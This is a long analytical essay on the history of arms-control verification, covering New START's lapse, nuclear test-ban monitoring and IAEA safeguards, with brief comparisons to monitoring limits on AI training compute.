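Neither side could have counted the other's warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that almost every Russian launcher for short-range nuclear weapons can also fire conventional ones, so counting launchers would overstate the number of warheads. But both sides had reasons not to cheat. American commanders in Europe had little use for shells that would have exploded on allied territory, and Soviet leaders were at least as worried as Bush about losing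 control of their warheads. Each side wanted most of its own withdrawals anyway, so neither needed to trust the other very much.

The reductions appear to have been very large. Estimates of the Soviet short-range stockpile in 1991 range from about 15,000 to 22,000 warheads. The US government now estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 1,794, with low confidence. Poverty and ageing warheads must account for some of the decline, since Russia could not have maintained the Soviet stockpile in the 1990s whatever it had promised. The estimates are also not fully independent. Kristensen and colleagues warn that most public numbers come from the US military, which tends to plan for the worst, and that later reports cite one another.

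American officials have said since 2004 that Russia did not destroy all the warheads for its ground forces. Russia has replied that it kept its word and that the steps were goodwill gestures, not legal obligations. Outsiders cannot settle this because the Soviet Union never declared how many warheads it had at the start, so, unlike in Syria, they have no declaration to check.

The promises also allowed both countries to keep short-range bombs for aircraft and to design new weapons, and both are now partly reversing what they did in 1991. Russia says it has put short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, from which it withdrew such weapons in 1992. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance*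 (2026) reports that a Pentagon review will give short-range weapons a larger role. But the sharp rise in Russia's stock of these weapons that American commanders predicted around 2021 has not happened, and in March 2026 the State Department still saw no sign of a large increase. The promises have lasted 35 years, a long time for commitments that nobody could check, but they have lasted best where the countries did not want the weapons back.

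### New START without inspections

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Unlike SALT I, it counted warheads, which was possible because inspectors visited the bases. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them.

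In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. Each side again had to monitor the other from outside, as under SALT I, but New START also limited warheads, which satellites cannot see.

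The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the inspections the United States had lost. At the start of each one, Russia had to state how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The American inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could check up to ten missiles a year, too few to prove the total but enough to make a false declaration risky. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, German and Russian experts, expected both sides to keep counting missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence but to become steadily less sure about the number of warheads.

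Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In January 2023 the U.S. State Department said it could not determine that Russia had complied throughout 2022. But it thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of that year and that any earlier excess was militarily insignificant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Two years later the department was highly confident that Russia had carried out no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It added that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. Russia repeated its promise in December 2024 but would not discuss the American concerns.

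The State Department did not conclude that any of this threatened national security. The limit was still working by the older American test of "adequate" verification, since the United States could rule out the violations that would matter most, but it failed the Reagan administration's stricter test.

Outside estimates are too rough to show whether Russia is within the treaty limit. In March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total, 1,596, is 3% over the limit before counting any bombers, yet they judge that Russia appears to remain within it. The estimate could easily be off by a few dozen warheads either way.

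A small excess over New START's warhead limit matters less than a fast build-up. Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60% using missiles and bombers it already has. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it could arm its bombers within days, but that fully loading its submarines could take months and rearranging the warheads on its land-based missiles could take several years. The treaty was weakest on bombers, the fastest route. It counted each bomber as a single warhead however many it could carry, and it left out the weapons stored at bomber bases. It also did not cover warheads in reserve, Russia's short-range weapons or China, which now has about 620 warheads.

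### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally reply before the deadline. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump wrote that experts should instead work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, then said that the United States had rejected the offer, and called New START a "bad deal".

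Reports of an informal arrangement circulated at the same time. In the 7 February podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Ten days later an interviewer asked Yeaw about a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits. "I know of no such agreement," Yeaw replied, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026). Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said Moscow would keep to the limits if Washington did, an offer that did not require the United States to sign anything.

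Some Americans welcomed the treaty's end. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) argues that Trump made the right decision. In 2023, Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee had argued more generally that agreements nobody can enforce only undermine American security. Their objection is strongest if the United States needs more deployed warheads to deter Russia and China together, because a promise to Russia would then prevent it from deploying them. If it doesn't need more, another year of unverified limits would have done very little harm. The Pentagon review might reduce the need. The Arms Control Association reports that the review will put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces before they can be used, a mission that has long driven demand for more strategic weapons.

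Neither government seems to have rushed to exceed the old limits, whatever it said. Kristensen and colleagues judged in May 2026 that Russia appeared to be under them. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, conceded that the United States was not yet talking about adding warheads, though he said it was ready to add them quickly and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (reported in Mamrov (2026), *Гатилов*). Congress had already provided $62 million towards reopening submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START.

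This may be inertia more than restraint. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that both countries planned their new missiles and submarines assuming the limits would continue, and that both programmes are late. Adding warheads would take crews and money that neither has to spare. A government with these problems would probably behave the same way for a year or two even if it had promised nothing.

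The superpowers have kept to an expired limit before. When SALT I ran out in October 1977, each announced that it would keep observing the terms, and the Soviet Union retired older missile submarines for years afterwards as it launched new ones. But those limits covered things that satellites could count, and the two sides were negotiating a successor. In August 2026 a source told the newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists suggests an arrangement that would suit such poor relations, in which each side would use government or commercial satellites to count the other's launchers and bombers. This would be easier to check than New START's warhead limit but would leave the same gap as SALT I.

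On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not limit any weapon. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Putin's offer to keep to the New START limits covered only one year, so Russia will have to decide in 2027 whether to continue.

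## Nuclear test bans: agreements whose checks were added later

Limits on nuclear testing have mostly become easier to check, unlike New START, which became harder to check once it lost its inspectors. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned only the tests they could detect from abroad. In 1974 the two superpowers capped the size of underground tests, and in 1996 most of the world's governments backed a ban on every nuclear explosion. Monitoring took decades to improve. A test ban restrains weapons indirectly, because a government that can't explode a new type of warhead has trouble knowing whether it works.

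### Three inspections or seven

The first limit on nuclear testing was an unverified moratorium, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. American officials worried that the Soviet Union was cheating in secret, but it broke the moratorium openly. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and had exploded three weapons by 5 September. President Kennedy ordered underground tests that day, but the United States did not begin a series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

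Underground tests were the hardest part of a permanent ban. Fallout reveals an explosion in the air, but a buried one mostly shakes the ground, and seismologists at the time could not always tell it from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to a chronology in TIME, in 1960 the United States suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union proposed three, an offer it withdrew in November 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three would amount to spying.

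Khrushchev accepted inspections again in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets thought Dean would accept two to four inspections, while Dean remembered saying eight to ten. Washington lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, but Moscow would not go above three, and in July Khrushchev withdrew that offer.

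*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. If instruments recorded, say, 70 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and one was a nuclear test, three inspections chosen at random would have about a 4% chance of reaching the right site, and seven would have a 10% chance. With either number, inspectors would have needed other intelligence to know where to go, as in Syria.

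Scientists from both countries had proposed replacing inspectors with sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". Khrushchev offered two or three. Kennedy's science adviser warned that such stations could not yet replace inspections, because Americans knew so little about Soviet earthquakes. The Soviet Union's secrecy about its territory was therefore one reason the United States wanted so much access to it.

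Once the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, they needed only 12 days to agree on a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, since each side could look for breaches with its own instruments. Both sides could still develop weapons through underground tests, and American agencies began preparing a series of larger ones in August 1963, a month before the Senate approved the treaty.

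The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty only on condition that the United States remained able to respond if the Soviet Union broke it. The Senate attached several such safeguards, including one to keep the facilities for atmospheric testing ready for prompt use. This was a direct but costly remedy for lulling. In 1990, Senator John Glenn asked whether that safeguard was still worth keeping.

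### The 150-kiloton limit and the yield dispute

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, which seismic stations abroad could also have monitored. The defense secretary insisted on at least 150. The limit did not take effect until 1976, which gave American laboratories time to test the larger warheads they already had in mind.

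Both governments planned to check the limit from outside, using seismic waves. Analysts measure the waves at many stations, convert their size into a magnitude, and then convert the magnitude into a yield with the formula

M = a + b log q + c

where:

- M is the magnitude;
- q is the yield in kilotons;
- a and b are constants that come from past explosions of known yield;
- c corrects for the rock beneath the test site.

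The last term caused most of the trouble. The American constants came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so an explosion there looks bigger than the same explosion in Nevada. The United States had already seen the effect in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

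Suppose b is 0.75 and the right correction is 0.4 units of magnitude. These values are illustrative because the ones the US government used are secret. With no correction, analysts would overestimate every Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.75), or about 3.4, and would report a legal 150-kiloton test as about 510 kilotons. With half the correction, they would report it as about 280 kilotons.

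The US Air Force, which ran the monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet Union rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. It did not want to underestimate Soviet tests, so it chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, and the Air Force applied it. The smaller correction made false accusations more likely, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

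Some critics thought even the half correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid challenging Moscow, which made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons appear legal. The timing was convenient, but the geological effect was real. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) concluded that neglecting geology had led to overestimated yields and incorrect claims of cheating. The seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a government testing up to a limit.

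Even with the right correction, individual estimates vary. Officials described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test would have only a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both appearing to comply would be 1 in 1,600.

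The treaty included a way to find the right correction. Each side had to tell the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, but the United States could not get the data that would have reduced their doubts until the treaty was ratified. The two sides finally exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years late.

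### On-site measurement before ratification

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around an American technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The bomb's shock wave crushes the cable, and they calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch a test of the method. The cable measurements put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic measurements put it at 140. American officials said the test had been within the limit and neither government had a problem with it.

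A congressional study that year found that CORRTEX was not much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic monitoring. CORRTEX also works only if the testing state announces the test and lets someone drill beside the bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests. A former Pentagon official wrote that colleagues who opposed a complete ban saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed work on how to monitor such a ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the dispute over verification served largely to delay a ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that favoured a ban, but the Pentagon official was a colleague of people who opposed it.

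The council also got access that governments had failed to arrange. In 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. American universities later planned about 20 across the Soviet Union. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 official stations, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

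Under new protocols signed in June 1990, each side could inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons and measure the yield of any above 50. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) explains why these thresholds are so far below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Without inspections, a 300-kiloton test would only have to look like 150 kilotons, but to avoid inspection it would have to look like about 35, which would take years of digging and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

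The committee found that the Soviet Union could still slightly exceed 150 kilotons without the United States knowing for certain, but American experts could not think of a reason for it to do so. The committee also ruled out any major violation since 1976. When the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990, the two countries had already carried out about 500 tests under a limit that neither had ratified.

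### Twenty years of joint seismology

Seismologists from both blocs had meanwhile been designing a way to monitor a complete ban. The Group of Scientific Experts first met in Geneva in 1976, when no such ban existed. In 1984 its members ran a worldwide trial in which countries exchanged measurements read from their seismic records. In a second trial in 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves. In a third, which began in 1995, stations sent data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington. Daley cites the group as evidence that technical testing can come before political agreement, although he warns that the work took two decades and relied on existing arms-control institutions.

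The experts' design was useful only because governments had separately decided to stop testing. Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, France stopped in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a pause that autumn. No treaty provided for checking these national decisions. Formal negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994. India blocked consensus in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the United Nations, where 158 states voted for it and three against, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

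Stations in the treaty's monitoring network record seismic waves, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, reports that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating by February 2026. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, and it recorded all six North Korean tests.

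The network operates although the treaty is not in force. Forty-four named states must ratify it first, and nine have not (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The signatories set up a preparatory organisation in 1996 to build the stations before the treaty took effect, but they cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until it does. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia, Kommersant reported.

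Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. The only states known to have tested since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature are India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all refused to sign it. The treaty may have restrained its signatories, or governments that expected to test may have chosen not to sign.

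### Tests too small to detect

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and that the department he named does not test nuclear weapons. In February 2026 the American government accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. The alleged yield is 10 tons, a fiftieth of the smallest explosion the monitoring network can reliably detect.

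The CTBTO first replied that it had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later it added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, whose cause it could not determine. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) cited the first statement to refute the accusation, but the CTBTO's network can't rule out a 10-ton explosion because it can't recognise one.

Other evidence has not settled the matter. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no sign of a test that day and concluded that, if the charge is true, China must have muffled the explosion underground. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) thinks the American intelligence was probably strong because members of Congress with access to it have not disputed it, but that is weak support for such a serious charge.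 PISM also says that, six years later and without an inspection, nobody can easily prove either side right.

In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against nuclear testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw of the State Department also repeated a disputed American claim that Russia has tested in secret. Yeaw is right that the treaty's monitoring network cannot verify a ban on explosions of every size. But the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says the network works better than the treaty's negotiators expected. Monitoring has therefore improved since 1996.

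Visits to test sites could help even before the treaty takes effect. Campaigners suggested them in 2005, and some governments dismissed the idea as premature. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on better ways to monitor small tests. CNN reported in October that China had suggested reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it. The United States also set off a buried chemical explosion on 30 September to help improve its own detection, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

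### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has written a history of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence alone cannot show whether verification is "adequate". As Daley summarises her argument, instruments have known limits, evasion has drawbacks, and false alarms occur at measurable rates. These facts narrow the range of reasonable positions, but politicians still have to choose how much risk to accept. Muffling a test explosion was possible, for example, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulty and risks of cheating.

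The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit fits this account well. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because sustained cheating would show up and a single oversized test would achieve little. The Reagan administration treated the same uncertainty as a reason not to ratify. Once analysts had better data and had calibrated their estimates, the Senate committee could rule out large violations, but this left open whether slight ones were tolerable.

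Daley expects similar arguments over a limit on compute for AI training. Engineers could estimate how likely monitors are to miss a secret training run of a given size, but governments would have to decide how large an undetected run they could tolerate. Governments that oppose a limit could keep asking for more certainty, and those that want one could accept too little.

### What let the checks improve

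The table shows how monitoring changed under each treaty.

| Treaty | What it limits | Checks at signing | Checks added since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors | The network built for the 1996 ban |
| 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Seismic stations abroad | Data exchange in 1988; on-site checks from 1990 |
| 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A network still to be built | 307 of 337 facilities running; no inspections yet |

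The biggest help was probably that seismic waves cross borders, so governments could improve their monitoring without the other side's permission. Earthquakes gave seismologists constant practice and a separate reason to build stations, and countries also use the network's data for tsunami warnings. Negotiators trying to add checks to the biological weapons ban had no comparable signal, and people monitoring AI would not have one either. A large data centre is visible from outside, but its appearance does not reveal what its chips are computing.

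Better seismometers would not have produced the agreements of 1990 and 1996 without political changes as well. Gorbachev's government admitted foreign seismologists and inspectors, and both superpowers had less need for large tests as their missiles became more accurate.

It is harder to say whether the early treaties led to the later ones. The 1974 treaty gave both governments a reason to calibrate their instruments and set a precedent for inspection. But President Carter left it unratified because he feared that a debate over a modest limit would endanger a complete ban, and the Reagan administration's long renegotiation suggests the fear was reasonable. In 1990 Glenn proposed lowering the limit in stages, to 15 kilotons and eventually to 1, proving the monitoring at each stage before the next cut. Governments instead stopped testing first, then lowered the limit straight from 150 kilotons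 to zero.

So Baker's finding that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones holds for test bans, but the process was slow. Sixteen years passed between the signing of the 150-kiloton limit and the agreement on on-site checks, and 33 between the first treaty and the complete ban. Thirty years after that, inspectors still cannot visit a suspicious site. The superpowers could safely wait because a few undetected tests would not have upset the balance between two large arsenals. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the agreement can become too costly to monitor in less than two years. Daley therefore suggests that American and Chinese experts start testing AI monitoring methods in short cycles, before their governments have agreed on any limit.

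## Nuclear safeguards: stricter inspections and the states that refuse them

Fewer states may sign an agreement if governments ask for inspectors from the start instead of adding checks over decades, as the test-ban negotiators did. Nuclear safeguards are a fairly direct test of this. Most states had already accepted one level of inspection when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, offered a stricter one in 1997. About three-quarters of those states have since accepted the stricter level, and the rest include several that other governments most want to inspect.

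### What the first safeguards checked

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under that agreement, the state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras to make sure none goes missing.

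West Germany and Japan objected because they feared that inspectors would slow their nuclear industries and pass commercial secrets to American and British competitors, whose own plants would not be inspected. President Johnson tried to answer the complaint in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA too. Negotiators also confined routine inspections to agreed points inside declared plants. They accepted this limit on access to get states to join, and it later became a problem in Iraq.

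Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly trying to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year, and each time they found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were developing enrichment methods in buildings there that the inspectors did not enter. A larger plant at Tarmiya used giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that few Western analysts were looking for.

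Even the declared fuel was not secure. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract enough enriched uranium from this fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors came in November and again found nothing missing. Without the Gulf War, Iraq could have removed the fuel after one visit and had months to process it before the next, so inspectors might have detected the removal too late for anyone to respond.

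Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, when the ceasefire gave inspectors far wider access. A defector described the programme's electromagnets, and inspectors photographed trucks hauling them away. NTI lists two other cases that persuaded governments the IAEA needed more powers. South Africa disclosed that it had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and North Korea failed to declare its activities accurately and then refused to cooperate.

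### What the Additional Protocol added

The Additional Protocol is a second agreement that a state can sign with the IAEA. It covers "both declared and possible undeclared activities" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021). The state must report even on work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also take samples elsewhere in the country to resolve doubts about hidden work. The state may cover equipment to protect commercial secrets.

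The IAEA needs both agreements in force before it can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material, including any it may not have declared, is in peaceful use. This takes time. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 states had received this conclusion and the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others.

The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025, of which 144 also had the protocol and 47 did not. Guinea and Somalia brought both a safeguards agreement and the protocol into force in 2026.

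These totals make inspection look more popular than it is, because more than half of the 191 states had almost nothing to inspect and so gave up very little by signing. Ninety-nine of them had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the ordinary rules for a state with little or no nuclear material. Thirteen of these states had an old version that suspends even the IAEA's right to carry out checks, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them.

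### Who refuses, and why

Many of the 47 are probably just uninterested in the protocol. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iran are different because each has a nuclear programme or has worried its neighbours with one. Algeria signed the protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

Brazil has given several reasons for refusing stricter inspections. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying that it had to protect their design, and the IAEA settled for a partial view. The Brazilian navy, which developed the centrifuges, is also working on a nuclear-powered submarine. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further nuclear restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Brazil also opposes making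 a voluntary measure the standard for everyone, as Hiroshima for Peace reports. Other governments worry less about Brazil than they otherwise would, because it and Argentina have inspected each other through a joint agency since the early 1990s.

Egypt objects to taking on more obligations while Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, remains outside the NPT. South Africa has long criticised the nuclear powers for failing to disarm, but it still concluded an Additional Protocol in 2002 and wants every other state to do the same.

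Saudi Arabia may get American nuclear technology without the protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* describes a planned agreement that would give inspectors the protocol's short notice periods, but only at declared sites. Congress has yet to approve it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the terms "very satisfactory". He is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. Short-notice visits would make it harder to misuse a declared plant, but they would not have exposed an undeclared one like Tarmiya. Hidden plants are the greater worry because the Saudi crown prince has said that his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

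### Iran accepts access, then withdraws it

Iran has applied the protocol twice without ratifying it. It first did so from 2003, after the exposure of a secret enrichment plant, until 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. It began again in January 2016 under a deal with the major powers that lifted sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran told the IAEA in February 2021 that it would stop applying the protocol that month, according to a timeline by the broadcaster KVIA. Iran therefore accepted the stricter inspections for nearly three years after the United States left the deal, and stopped after losing most of the benefits it had received in return.

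Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then passed a law halting all cooperation beyond basic safeguards until its facilities were safe from attack, as IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reports. By November the IAEA (2025) had inspectors back at many of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. Inspections stopped altogether when the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant.

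The IAEA (2026) said in June that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning it could no longer trace the material from its last measurements. The loss covers 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) cites Grossi's estimate that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

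An interim accord between Iran and the United States in June 2026 did not settle the dispute over inspections. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi read the accord as requiring inspections, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow any. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss access while Trump was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, the Iranian state broadcaster Press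 TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

The European Union is right that Iran cannot legally suspend its safeguards agreement. But Iran's stated fear is much like the one that led Saddam Hussein to obstruct inspectors, and two rounds of bombing have made it easier to believe. A government hiding enriched uranium would give the same explanation, however, and Iran has done little to make its own more credible. In June 2025 it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to make their first visit on the day the bombing began. Liechtenstein reports that the inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is.

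### Membership compared

If strict inspection drove states away, treaties with inspectors should have fewer members than treaties without them.

| Agreement | Members | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 | No inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Inspections of declared sites and industry; challenge inspections available |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements | 191 in June 2025 | Mostly declared material and sites |
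| Additional Protocol | 144 in June 2025 | Wider access, including to look for undeclared work |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 178 ratifications by 2024; not in force | Sensor network; no inspections yet |

The chemical weapons ban has more members than the biological one, even though only the chemical ban has inspections. Egypt and Israel are outside both, so dislike of inspectors can't fully explain why they stayed out. But the five agreements differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of inspection. Some absences are also more serious than others, and the test ban's holdouts include the three largest nuclear powers.

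Several features of the chemical ban made inspection easier to accept. It gives no country a permanent right to the weapons, so it avoids the complaint that Brazil and Egypt make about the nuclear rules. Because only eight members have declared stockpiles, the treaty affected chemical companies more than armies in most countries. Companies in several countries helped design the inspections and hosted trial visits to find out what inspectors might learn. And no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no government has yet had to undergo the most intrusive part of the treaty.

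Trade restrictions gave the chemical industry a reason to want inspectors. Treaty members may not sell the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members. From April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, they also had to stop trading chemicals on the second list with non-members, including some used in ordinary products such as inks. To sell chemicals on the third list to a non-member, exporters need a written assurance from its government. The American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out of the treaty could cost its member companies as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

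A government that joins the chemical weapons ban for the trade benefits must also accept its inspectors. But it can often buy nuclear reactors without accepting the stricter nuclear inspections, because those are in a separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, and some suppliers will sell to states that haven't signed it. This is probably the main reason the protocol has about 50 fewer members than the chemical weapons ban. It would also explain why the American decision not to insist on the protocol in the Saudi deal matters beyond Saudi Arabia, since other buyers can ask for the same terms.

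### Broader or deeper

Political scientists have argued about the same problem in general terms. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) recommends starting with a few committed states and admitting others later, and tests the idea on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

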